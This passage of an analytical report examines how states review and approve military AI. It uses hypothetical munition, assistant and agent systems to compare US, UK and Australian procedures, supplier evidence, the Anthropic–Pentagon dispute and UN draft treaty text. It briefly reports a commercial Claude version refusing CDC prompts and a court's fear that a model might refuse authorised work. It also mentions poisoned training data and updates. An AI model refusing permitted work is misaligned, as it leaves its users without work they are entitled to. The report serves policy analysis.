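There is a serious case for speed, because people can die while a working defence awaits approval. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* that reviewers must treat delay as an operational risk, and by November Vincent was reporting a surge in unauthorised drone flights over American bases. Suppose a base loses one soldier a month to drones that a new system would stop. Thirty days of extra trials would then mean about one more death. But if skipping the trials adds a 1 in 100 chance that the system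 shoots down an airliner with 150 people aboard, the expected toll is 1.5 deaths. Different numbers could reverse this result, and the chance of hitting an airliner is hard to estimate without the trials.

Delaying an update usually does less harm than delaying a new system, because the base can keep using the old version and loses only the improvement. The exception is an update that counters a new enemy tactic, because the old version may then be nearly useless.

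The memorandum does not treat the two risks quite equally. An official who rejects a request must sign a written explanation and send it to the task force, but the published accounts mention no similar duty for an official who approves one. A tired reviewer may therefore approve a doubtful case because it is less work. However, the press release says that the memorandum does not authorise anyone to break the law or compromise public safety. Goussac and Liivoja accept that states may speed up procurement, but want them to plan carefully where the legal review fits so that it remains an effective safeguard.

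The interim approval is perhaps the memorandum's most useful idea for AI. Officials can limit it in time or by conditions when tests indicate low or manageable risk. A retrained counter-drone gun could enter service after a few hundred trials without a failure, for use only where no civilian aircraft fly and with a person confirming each shot. The ministry could relax those conditions as the number of trials grew. The approval would need to expire automatically on a set date, because a unit that depends on the gun is unlikely to check promptly whether the remaining trials took place.

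## National approval procedures and evidence from suppliers

An approval that expires on a set date helps only if an official has to sign the next one. National procedures determine which official signs and which systems need approval. The official depends on evidence that companies hold, and much of that evidence is hard to get for general-purpose models.

### Directive 3000.09

The United States has published more than most states about how it approves autonomous weapons. The main rules are in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the Department of Defense first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. (The department has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025.)

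The directive covers both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Semi-autonomous weapons engage only the targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. Developers must design both kinds so that people can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This standard does not require a person to approve every strike, and the directive does not ban autonomous weapons. Campaigners want a stronger standard, meaningful human control, according to a Bloomberg report republished by NDTV.

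The weapon must work as expected in realistic conditions, against an enemy who takes countermeasures. It must also finish an engagement within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask the operator. System A, the loitering munition, would meet this second requirement with its 30-minute timer and its boundary if both work. After a software change, testers must check that critical safety features still function. The directive sets no maximum error rate, so the officials who run the programme have to set a figure, such as 1 wrongful attack in 1,000 searches.

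Most autonomous weapons also need a senior review before formal development and another before fielding. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve development. For fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. Lawyers must complete a preliminary legal review before the development decision and a full one before fielding. A variant of an approved weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures differ substantially from the original's. This is close to a test of material change, although someone must still decide which differences are substantial.

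Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior review. So are supervised weapons, such as a ship's close-in gun, that defend a staffed base or crewed ship against sudden or massed attacks. Supervised weapons that target equipment to protect deployed drones are also exempt, as are weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment. The deputy secretary can waive the senior review, but not the legal review, when there is an urgent military need.

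System A attacks crewed vehicles and does not defend a base, so no exemption for autonomous weapons applies to it. Its developers might still call it semi-autonomous, arguing that the operator selects a specific group of targets by confirming before launch that vehicles of this class in the area belong to the enemy. This argument seems weak for a munition that searches 20 square kilometres for vehicles the operator may never have seen. But if officials accepted it, System A would skip the senior review. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) calls the lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means a critical gap, and would update the Pentagon's definitions.

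### Why the assistant falls outside the directive

The directive applies to weapon systems and excludes unarmed platforms. System B, the intelligence assistant, proposes targets to officers and is not connected to a weapon, so it does not need the directive's tests or senior review. The directive also does not cover System C, the agent, because its drones are unarmed and an officer approves every strike order.

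Connecting System B to a weapon might still not require the senior review, because the combined system could count as semi-autonomous. Software in such a weapon may find and identify potential targets and bring them to the operator's attention, as long as the operator decides which ones to engage. The combined system would have to pass the directive's tests, but a general-purpose model could propose hundreds of targets a day without any of the senior officials having examined it.

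The department can defend this arrangement because the directive is meant to control weapons that attack without a further human decision, and with System B an officer does decide. But the directive's threshold does not depend on how much the officer relies on the software.

The threshold also does not depend on how broad a system's capabilities are. A munition steered by a general-purpose model would go through the same senior review as System A, although its developers would find it much harder to show that it works as expected.

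### Changes in Washington since 2025

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security. *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the memorandum gives the department 90 days to update its directive on autonomy in weapon systems and requires yearly reviews after that. The deadline was 3 September, but no news of an updated directive seems to have appeared by late November, so the 2023 version is probably still in force.

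The memorandum calls for AI systems that are reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It also replaces a 2024 memorandum by President Biden and its associated guidance, which required risk assessments and realistic testing for a list of high-impact uses. That guidance sorted AI by use, so it could cover decision-support software that Directive 3000.09 does not. Edwards reports that officials had 90 days to write new governance policies for AI in national security systems, and those policies will determine whether anything similar replaces the 2024 guidance.

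Officials also had 120 days to change procurement so that agencies could quickly adopt advanced models from several suppliers. Defense Secretary Hegseth's AI strategy of 9 January 2026 aimed to deploy new models even faster, within 30 days of their public release. In 30 days, testers running 100 trials a day would complete about a sixth of the 17,970 trials for System B's six combinations of task and language. The AI test range planned in the memorandum could help if the department builds it before the models arrive.

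The department also revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 but did not publish it. Bloomberg reviewed the text and reported, in an article on NDTV, that a new chapter contrasts today's systems, in which a human initiates actions, with future ones "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The doctrine says the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems. It warns against over-reliance on AI output and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but does not provide them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

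Doctrine does not authorise anyone to field a weapon. If System C began launching strikes while an officer only watched, it would become an autonomous weapon system and need the senior review under Directive 3000.09. If it only began moving its drones without the officer's approval, the directive would still not apply, even though the officer would have less influence over what the drones looked at. A headquarters can therefore automate much of the targeting process without triggering the directive.

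The department has fewer people to check its testing. The Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which issued the 2024 manual on testing AI, oversees the armed services' operational tests and reports on them to Congress. In May 2025 Hegseth cut its staff from 94 to 46 and ended its contractor support, arguing that the office duplicated work done elsewhere. The services run most of the tests themselves, so the tests have not necessarily got worse. But a service that wants a weapon also employs the people who test it, and Congress created the office in 1983 to provide an independent check. That check is likely to be less thorough with half the staff and short deadlines, such as the ten days for legal reviews of counter-drone weapons.

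### The United Kingdom

In Britain, military lawyers at the Ministry of Defence's Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre conduct the Article 36 legal reviews. A separate policy document, JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, sets the rules for AI. The ministry published its main part in November 2024.

JSP 936 applies to AI throughout defence, including office software, so it covers System B whether or not System B counts as a means of warfare. It turns the ethical principles that the ministry adopted in 2022, such as reliability and human understanding of the system, into duties for project teams. Each major defence organisation appoints a senior officer for responsible AI. Teams assess a project's ethical risks throughout its life. More serious risks need approval from more senior people, and the most serious need approval from a minister.

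The procedure is the same for narrow and broad systems, but it can account for breadth in a way the American directive cannot. A team that cannot list what staff will ask System B has good reason to rate the risk as high, which sends the decision to someone more senior. The result depends on the team's honesty, because a team in a hurry could describe System B as a summarising tool and rate its risk on that basis.

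Sari and Evans criticise the British approach because its legal guidance lags behind its ethical guidance. System B's project team could follow the ethical guidance, record that the model's summaries sometimes leave out information about civilians, and list this as a risk to manage. The team would still not know whether System B needs an Article 36 review, or how many omissions would make it unlawful for officers to rely on the summaries.

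Part of this lag is understandable, since the law is unsettled on both questions. The ministry could still settle the procedural question by telling teams which kinds of decision-support software they must send to the weapons lawyers. Ethical guidance is a poor substitute because it involves weighing risks against benefits, and teams must follow the rule of distinction whatever the benefits.

### Australia

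In a 2019 paper for a UN expert group, Australia described human control over autonomous weapons as a system of measures, from design and testing through training and rules of engagement to evaluation after an operation. Under this approach, a commander's ability to foresee what System A will do depends partly on training done months earlier, so a reviewer should examine the training as well as the munition.

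Australian defence scientists have also proposed a way to get legal evidence from contractors. *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (Devitt et al., 2021), which is not official policy, suggests that the contractor on a higher-risk project write a Legal and Ethical Assurance Program Plan. The main advantage is that the contractor has to explain early on how its system will comply with the law, while it can still change the design or plan the missing tests.

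Australia's legal review is also the same for general-purpose and task-specific systems. A general-purpose system is reviewed only if officials regard it as a weapon, means or method of warfare. Copeland's functional approach would subject more software to review.

The three hypothetical systems would fare differently under these rules. The American and British columns leave out those states' separate legal reviews of weapons.

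| | US senior review | British JSP 936 | Australian legal review |
|---|---|---|---|
| **System A, loitering munition** | Yes, unless officials class it as semi-autonomous | Yes | Yes |
| **System B, intelligence assistant** | No | Yes | Only if officials treat it as a means or method of warfare |
| **System C, agent** | No, while officers approve every strike order | Yes | Only if officials treat it as a means or method of warfare |

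### What a reviewer needs from a supplier

Under any of these procedures, the reviewer needs information that the supplier has and the ministry usually lacks:

| Evidence | What the reviewer uses it for | Difficulty with a general-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| **Training data** | To find conditions the system has not met, and to keep test cases separate | The data is vast, and the supplier may treat it as a trade secret. |
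| **Test results** | To see what the supplier has measured and which trials to repeat | Most results concern general abilities, not military tasks. |
| **Known failures** | To write conditions of use and warn commanders | Failures depend on instructions and tools that the supplier may never see. |
| **Version history** | To match each test result to the version in service | One product name can cover several models. |
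| **Notice of changes** | To finish testing before a new version enters service | The supplier plans releases for all its customers. |
| **Access for testing** | To check the supplier's claims and look for new failures | The ministry may reach the model only through another company's platform. |

A summary of test results is much less useful than the records behind it, because the records let a reviewer catch careless reporting with little work. Suppose the maker of System A reports 2,995 clean trials and hands over the recordings. If the maker wrongly reported about 90 of those trials (3 per cent) as clean, a reviewer who checks 100 recordings at random has about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of the errors.

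If the maker has concealed only three wrongful attacks, enough to invalidate its claim of fewer than 1 in 1,000, this check has about a 10 per cent chance of finding any of them. The reviewer would have to examine about 1,900 recordings to have a 95 per cent chance, and it would probably be cheaper to have an independent witness at the trials.

With System B, the reviewer could check all of the supplier's answers and still learn little about target proposals, because the supplier mostly tested something else. The ministry has to write its own test cases, so it needs access to the model more than it needs the supplier's results. The supplier's knowledge of failures is still valuable, since the supplier may have seen the same weakness with other customers. But it may be reluctant to describe that weakness in writing to a customer who could repeat it to a competitor or a court.

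The number of companies involved adds to the difficulty. One company may train the model, another host it, and a third build the platform that analysts use. If System B leaves a report out of a summary, the cause could be the model or the way the platform searches for documents. The platform company cannot provide training data it never had, and the model's developer may have no contract with the ministry.

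A ministry also has less bargaining power with the supplier of a language model than with the supplier of System A. It can write its demands for evidence into the contract for System A before work starts, but a language model already exists, and its supplier can sell it elsewhere if the ministry's terms are too demanding. The ministry has the best chance of getting test access and notice of changes before it signs, because a threat to stop using the model is not very credible once thousands of staff depend on it.

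Outside researchers could test general-purpose language models in simulated wars because anyone can buy access to them, whereas nobody outside the armed forces can test System A this way. A reviewer may therefore find more public evidence about the general weaknesses of System B's model than about a munition's recognition software, but the version on a classified network may differ from the public one.

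### How the Pentagon tests Claude

A lawsuit has made some of these arrangements public. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the Pentagon receives and tests Anthropic's model, Claude. US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used special versions, called Claude Gov, through other companies' platforms.

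Cloud providers and the department test each new model before they approve it for operational use. Their evaluators give it prompts that imitate real work and compare its answers with baselines and human responses. Anthropic responds to feedback but does not run or supervise these evaluations. Once the model is in service, Anthropic cannot see the department's prompts, change the model, or shut it down.

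Most of this comes from a declaration by Anthropic's head of public sector. The company has an interest in describing the tests as thorough, but the government did not rebut the declaration and relied on that account of the testing in its own argument. The order does not give the error rates that a legal reviewer would want.

The arrangement makes version control easier than for a service that changes without warning. A deployed Claude model is static, so the department can finish its tests before replacing one version with the next. But unlike companies updating conventional software, Anthropic has to train a new model that completely replaces the old one. Every update therefore requires a new review of each approved use.

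### The dispute over contract limits

Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon was looser than its commercial one. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, by January 2026 the policy allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but it always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform, and the Pentagon asked for a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two bans.

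Hegseth's strategy of 9 January 2026 required an "any lawful use" clause in the department's AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic until the evening of 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, with a six-month phase-out for some. In early March the department designated the company a supply chain risk under two statutes.

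Anthropic's main argument about weapons concerned reliability. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told officials that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be. He said the company based its limits on its knowledge of how its models behave and fail. On surveillance, he argued that existing law was not written for what AI makes possible, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He accepted that the department makes military decisions, and offered to help it move to another supplier.

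According to Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance*, the Pentagon responded that the restrictions were unnecessary because legislation or military policy already covered them. In a February statement quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department did not want to use AI for mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or for autonomous weapons without human involvement.

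Officials also objected to giving a supplier a say in operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, similarly argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a supplier that keeps control over lawful military uses of a critical system creates operational uncertainty.

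The Pentagon is right that no commander should have to call a company during an attack. A supplier that grants exceptions case by case would be making decisions that the state is responsible for, and it would know far less about the situation than the commander.

The claim that existing rules already covered the restrictions is weaker, at least for weapons. Directive 3000.09 allows autonomous weapons that pass its reviews, the president had ordered an update of it by June, and the April doctrine anticipates completely autonomous systems. A use can also be unsafe even if no law forbids it in general. If Claude cannot reliably enough distinguish a lorry full of soldiers from one full of refugees, using it to choose targets may be unlawful for that reason. A legal reviewer should therefore want to see Anthropic's warning and the test results behind it.

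### Two courts, two results

Judge Rita Lin of the California court ruled on 27 August 2026, mostly in Anthropic's favour. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had denied it a fair chance to respond. She also found that the designation exceeded the government's authority under the first statute, which concerns covert sabotage by an adversary, not an open disagreement about contract terms. The department remained free to choose another supplier.

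The government changed its account of the danger during the case. It first warned that Anthropic might alter Claude or shut it off during an operation. After the company explained that it had no access to deployed models, the government focused on the risk of Anthropic supplying a poisoned update. Lin answered that many suppliers of defence software could do the same.

The D.C. Circuit, an appeals court in Washington, heard the challenge under the other statute. It refused to suspend the designation in April and upheld it by two votes to one on 25 September, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The majority thought the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse national-security work that the department considered authorised. It said the statute's application depended "on what Anthropic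 does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* includes the quotation and reports that Lin's ruling was still in effect that day.

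The two courts seem to disagree about whether Anthropic's restrictions are built into the model, but both accounts can be true. The majority in Washington noted that Anthropic "encodes restrictions into Claude", whereas the California order calls the usage policy for the department a purely contractual limit that the company cannot enforce technologically. Training can make a model refuse some requests, and in 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until the company and its partners dealt with the problem. A contract can also forbid uses that the model would carry out if asked. A reviewer should test each new version for refusals, because an assistant that stops answering in the middle of an operation is unreliable whatever the reason.

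On 13 October, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear its case. It argued that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor, according to *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* (The Vanguard USA). *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raises no legal question of broad significance. Two days later, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the full court would probably rehear the case, because since 2018 it had reversed three major rulings in favour of the executive.

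As of 20 November the court had not announced a decision on the request, so the designation it had upheld still stood. The Pentagon could keep removing Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department. That ruling does not bar Claude from the rest of the federal government. The outcome will affect how freely suppliers can insist on limits, but neither ruling determined whether Claude is reliable enough for autonomous weapons.

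### Can a usage policy serve as a condition of use?

A supplier's usage policy and a condition of use in a legal review have different effects, even if their wording is identical, as it could be for a ban on lethal autonomous warfare. The review sets out what the armed forces may lawfully do, and commanders can turn its conditions into orders that bind their staff. The usage policy is part of a contract, so the ministry may lose its licence if it breaches the policy, but the breach is not in itself a breach of military orders or of IHL.

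The supplier may never find out that an officer has breached its usage policy. Claude Gov records risk scores for prompts, but Anthropic cannot see them, and the software cannot intervene. The ministry would have to detect misuse from its own logs, as it would for a condition it had written itself.

The policy also omits most of a reviewer's concerns. Anthropic's two bans would not have stopped System B from proposing the wrong building, because an officer approves each proposal and the policy allowed analysis of foreign intelligence. The bans also don't limit how many proposals an analyst handles in a shift or restrict the model to languages it reads well enough. A supplier writes its policy for many customers and cannot know these details.

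A supplier can also change its policy for commercial reasons or give it up in negotiations. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions for the department within a few months. Its reasons may have been good, but deleting a contract clause is not evidence that the model has become safer for the use in question.

The Pentagon's preferred clause, "any lawful use", does not specify which uses are lawful, so someone has to decide that for each use. In the United States, neither the weapons reviews nor Directive 3000.09 clearly requires anyone to do this for a decision-support system. Removing the supplier's limits therefore increases the need for the kind of review that System B can currently go without.

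A supplier's policy is most useful as evidence. If a company forbids a use because its model fails at it, the reviewer should ask for the test results and try to reproduce the failures. If the failures are real, the ministry should adopt the restriction as its own condition and, where possible, build it into the software around the model. The condition would then stay in force until a reviewer had a reason to lift it, even if the company changed its contract.

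Contract limits still have some value where the public has little reason to trust the state's own reviews, most of which are secret. The dispute over Claude became public because Anthropic refused to sign, and citizens learned more from it about the Pentagon's use of AI than they would from a confidential legal opinion. But this safeguard depends on the company, and a ministry that relies on one supplier's policy loses the limit when it switches to another. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that the department had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns.

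## Whether general-purpose systems should face stricter rules

Limits set by a supplier can disappear when a ministry changes supplier, which is one reason to put limits into law. Governments and lawyers disagree about whether new legal limits are needed. Some think existing law and the ordinary review are enough for every kind of system. Others would demand more evidence for riskier systems and approve them for fewer uses. A third group would keep certain systems out of weapons or targeting altogether. Governments have mostly debated autonomous weapons, so applying their views to System B, the intelligence assistant, or System C, the agent, takes some interpretation.

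### One body of law for every technology

States agree that IHL applies to a weapon whatever technology it uses. In March, Russia and the United States opposed new binding rules on autonomous weapons because they considered existing law sufficient, according to a Reuters report in Al-Monitor (2026). In September, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia said that it saw no convincing argument for preventive restrictions and that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm of war. It accepted that human control helps to ensure compliance, but wanted each state to decide what form that control takes.

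*Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) reports that the United States treats human judgement and control as useful guidance on how to comply with IHL, not as an existing legal requirement. Austria, Pakistan and the ICRC think that IHL already implicitly requires both.

On the view that existing law suffices, a reviewer would ask the same questions about System C as about System A, the loitering munition. The general-purpose system must meet the same standard, though its developers would find it harder to produce the evidence. If general-purpose models faced stricter rules, a contractor could also avoid them by training a language model further on one task and calling the result task-specific. Rules based on what a weapon does to people are harder to avoid by relabelling it.

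Reviewers might disagree about what to do when evidence is missing. Suppose testers cannot estimate how often System B makes mistakes with reports in a third language. One reviewer might refuse to approve that use until they can, while another might approve it because nothing shows that it is unlawful. The cautious reviewer seems to be right, since Article 36 requires a state to determine whether a use would be lawful, and a state that approves a use without knowing this has not met the requirement. But most reviews are secret, so a government could take the permissive approach for years without other states noticing.

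### Reviews that demand more of some systems

Goussac and Liivoja argue that reviewers cannot apply the methods they developed for traditional weapons, or even for older software, unchanged. The four obstacles they identify are the breadth of military AI, its iterative development, its reliability and the role of industry. Their argument covers all military AI, but most of these features are more pronounced in general-purpose systems.

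Goussac and Liivoja call AI broad because it is a set of techniques that armed forces apply to targeting, command and surveillance, so a reviewer may have to consider many areas of law. A single general-purpose model can be nearly as broad, whereas System A looks for only one class of vehicle. When a system is developed iteratively, a review done before fielding may not remain valid afterwards. The ministry decides when to retrain System A, but System B may change whenever its supplier replaces the model.

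Reliability separates the two kinds of system less clearly. Goussac and Liivoja describe AI as opaque, brittle and open to tampering. System A's recognition software can be all three, but testers have a much better chance of finding its failures than those of a general-purpose system. Private firms hold much of the information and expertise that a review needs. Trade secrets, fear of liability, classification and a shortage of technical experts among reviewers can all keep them from the state. These obstacles affect System A too, although its maker has a single military customer to satisfy.

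Goussac and Liivoja conclude that legal reviews are essential but insufficient. They are essential because the law requires them and because other states have few other grounds for confidence. To provide that confidence, a state should disclose something about how it conducts reviews, at what stages and against which standards, though it need not publish the results.

Reviews are insufficient partly because of the four features, which better methods could mitigate. The more basic reason is that a review only applies existing law, so a national reviewer cannot settle how much human involvement the law should require or which uses states should rule out. Separate national reviews also do not lead states to interpret the law in the same way. Two allies could review identical copies of System C, disagree about whether it may task drones without an officer's approval, and never learn of the disagreement.

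Boulanin argues for stricter safeguards by ruling out the alternatives. He thinks a state can accept the risk of putting generative AI in weapons, avoid it, or reduce it through such safeguards. Accepting it makes no sense to him because researchers have documented the technology's limitations so well. Avoiding it could mean a pause until researchers have proper methods for evaluating reliability, which he considers a reasonable position. But he expects the United States, China and Russia to find a pause politically unacceptable, and to doubt each other's compliance even if they agreed to one.

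Most of the measures he lists come from the UN talks on autonomous weapons and a series of intergovernmental summits on responsible military AI:

| Type | What a state would do |
|---|---|
| **Technical** | Test the weapon for the circumstances in which forces expect to use it. Limit its targets, area, duration and scale. Check training data for bias and take steps against automation bias. |
| **Institutional** | Conduct legal reviews, train operators, tell commanders and their lawyers when they may lawfully use the weapon, and set up internal reporting of possible violations. |
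| **Policy** | Publish a national policy on military AI. Do not use a weapon if people cannot anticipate and control its effects as IHL requires. |

Boulanin wants developers to have a specific use to test for and a validation process they can repeat after every significant update. A ministry that licenses a model would need the supplier's cooperation for this.

The policy of not using weapons with unforeseeable effects matters more than its place in the table suggests. If nobody can anticipate what a munition steered by a language model will do, Boulanin's programme for reducing the risk rules it out, just as a pause would. In practice, demanding more evidence can have nearly the same effect as prohibiting a system if that evidence doesn't exist.

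Under graduated review, System B might need a short form for translating manuals and a test on a random sample of about 3,500 cases for proposing buildings as targets, with approval for two languages only. If the ministry then wanted the model to choose targets for a munition without an officer, the reviewer would require far more evidence and approve a much narrower use, perhaps only attacks on warships in an otherwise empty stretch of sea.

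Armed forces may not be this patient. Boulanin expected them to adopt generative AI in weapons slowly, because they usually want guarantees of reliability. They would also worry that someone had poisoned the internet text used to train the models, and they would need people with security clearances and military expertise to label data. But he also gave reasons a state might rush. The Soviet Union deployed satellites it knew often failed, because it wanted to show that it had them. Ukraine relaxed its certification of new systems during the war. AI companies need revenue to pay for expensive models, and some might lobby for looser safety requirements. Since he wrote in April 2025, the Pentagon has set out to field new models within 30 days of their release, so the pressure to hurry now seems stronger than the caution he expected, at least outside weapons themselves.

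### Keeping some systems out

The ICRC wants a binding treaty that would prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people directly, and restrict the rest. The UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, has made a similar proposal. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reports that he would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, whether by design or in practice, and systems whose functioning and effects people cannot adequately understand, predict or control.

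Neither proposal mentions general-purpose models. A munition whose effects nobody could predict would be illegal whether it was steered by a language model or a task-specific system. System B and System C would remain legal however unpredictable they were, because neither is an autonomous weapon.

In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024) object to using commercial foundation models (general-purpose models that companies sell) in intelligence, surveillance and targeting, whether or not a person approves each strike. They are concerned that nobody can reliably prevent personal information in the training data from contributing to targeting, and that adversaries can also obtain widely available models. They also argue that these models give an enemy new ways to attack the military systems that use them. They conclude that it may be necessary to insulate military AI and personal data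 from commercial foundation models.

This would rule out System B as it stands, but much of the objection concerns where the model comes from rather than how many tasks it can attempt. A ministry could avoid much of the problem by training its own language model on data it had vetted, although judging by Boulanin's point about labelling, this would probably be slow and expensive. Running a commercial model on a classified network is cheaper, but it doesn't address the risk that someone poisoned the data before the model was trained.

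A prohibition would also leave civilians less protected if the assistant works well. System B might read a report about families on the ground floor that an exhausted analyst would have skipped. Trials would need to test whether it does this more often than it leaves such a report out, and the results could differ between models.

### The experts' draft text

Diplomats have tried to combine these approaches. Bruun and colleagues describe growing support for a two-tier structure, which would prohibit autonomous weapons that forces cannot use in compliance with IHL and regulate all the others. The Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS) has worked on a text under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular types of weapon through separate protocols. The group had provisional consensus on the version of 18 December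 2025, set out in its *Rolling text* (2025).

That version prohibits the use of an autonomous weapon if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as IHL requires in the circumstances. Its other relevant provisions recommend that states limit target types, duration, area and the number of attacks a system can make by itself. They also recommend that states test the system, including in realistic simulations, and conduct a legal review. States should also review any modification that significantly affects the system's anticipated effects or how it identifies, selects and engages targets.

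The December text recommends that a system should not be able to change its mission parameters significantly without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning". This does not rule out learning in the field. If System A learned from its own searches what its target looks like under a new camouflage net, its target class, area and time limit would stay the same, but it might start attacking tractors by mistake. The provision on modifications would cover this only if gradual learning counts as a modification, so it would help to state that it does.

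An earlier draft recommended that effects be "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable" to the people responsible. Human Rights Watch objected to the removal of these words because it considers these qualities essential to meaningful human control. It also wanted to delete a phrase that presents the provisions on reviews and testing as "in addition to" states' legal obligations, since many states already have a legal duty to review weapons. Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (2026) makes the same request.

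The chair issued another version on 5 June 2026 and a draft final report in July, as UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists. Predictability and explainability were back by the time delegates debated the draft on 2 September. An automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), shows how much they cared about single words:

- **Predictability.** Australia and Singapore wanted a qualifier such as "adequately" or "sufficiently", and Britain proposed "sufficiently predictable". Ukraine thought the provision was common sense, since anyone responsible for a weapon must want it to be predictable and reliable.
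- **Traceability.** Britain preferred to refer only to explainability, because engineers use "traceable" for the ability to reconstruct how an AI system produced an output, not for finding the person responsible.
- **Testing.** Australia, Mexico and Ukraine wanted simulations to be "realistic". Britain wanted them only "when necessary", since other evidence may be enough.
- **Modifications.** Mexico and Belgium had concerns about the word "substantial" as the threshold for a new review. Britain and Mozambique preferred "material", which Britain called more familiar to weapons reviewers.
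- **Legal review.** Peru wanted to remove the words "as appropriate". Ukraine called weapons reviews an emerging standard of international law, and pointed out that some states outside Additional Protocol I have effective procedures while some parties have none.

The qualifiers are sensible because no weapon is perfectly predictable, but they leave each state with the difficult decision of how predictable a weapon must be. "Sufficiently predictable" could mean 1 wrongful attack in 1,000 searches in one country and 1 in 50 in another. The dispute about simulations matters more for an agent like System C than for System A, because reviewers can hardly test an agent thoroughly without a simulation that responds to it.

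The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September. The group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, told the preparatory committee that the report's measures are based on a requirement that people can understand a system's use and anticipated effects. Austria complained that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень*, American and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours editing the text and removed a requirement for a person to check military targets identified by AI before a strike. System A could not have met that requirement if it covered every strike, because nobody checks its target after launch.

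### System A and System C under the draft

The December text covers combinations of weapons and other components that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. System A fits this description. Its operator chooses the target class and search area, but under the text, setting the target's parameters does not exclude a system.

System C falls outside the text because it has no weapon and an officer approves every order. Every provision would therefore apply to the narrow munition and none to the broad agent. The text also sets no minimum for what counts as human intervention, so System C would probably stay outside it even if the officer approved each order in two seconds.

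If the ministry connected System C to a weapon and removed the approval step, the same provisions would apply to both systems. The text does not distinguish between narrow and broad systems, but some of its provisions would be much harder for the armed agent to meet:

| Provision in the December text | System A | System C, armed and without approval |
|---|---|---|
| **People can anticipate and limit effects** | Testers have measured error rates for its one target class. | Software can limit where and when it strikes. What it chooses to strike depends on its instructions and on what it has seen. |
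| **Limits on targets, duration, area and number of attacks** | Its design covers all four, since each munition strikes once. | Software can enforce the last three. The type of target depends on the model's own judgement. |
| **No significant change to the mission without a person** | Engineers turn off learning in the field. | The model stays the same, but it revises its plan at every step. Someone must define which changes need a person. |
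| **Review of significant modifications** | Mainly retraining and new settings. | Also new instructions, new tools and any replacement of the model. |
| **Testing in realistic simulations** | Useful, with live trials as a check. | Indispensable, with sessions of up to four hours. |

The word "identify" could also exclude some systems from the definition. India, Japan and Singapore wanted the definition to require all three functions, according to Bruun and colleagues, partly to avoid covering ordinary guided missiles. Human Rights Watch worried that including "identify" could narrow the scope too far. For example, a developer might argue that a munition is not autonomous because a language model at headquarters identifies the targets and the munition only selects among them and attacks. The phrase "functionally integrated combination" seems to counter this argument, since the language model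 would be one of the components. The developer's argument would be stronger if the two systems were less integrated, for example if they exchanged only a list once a day.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

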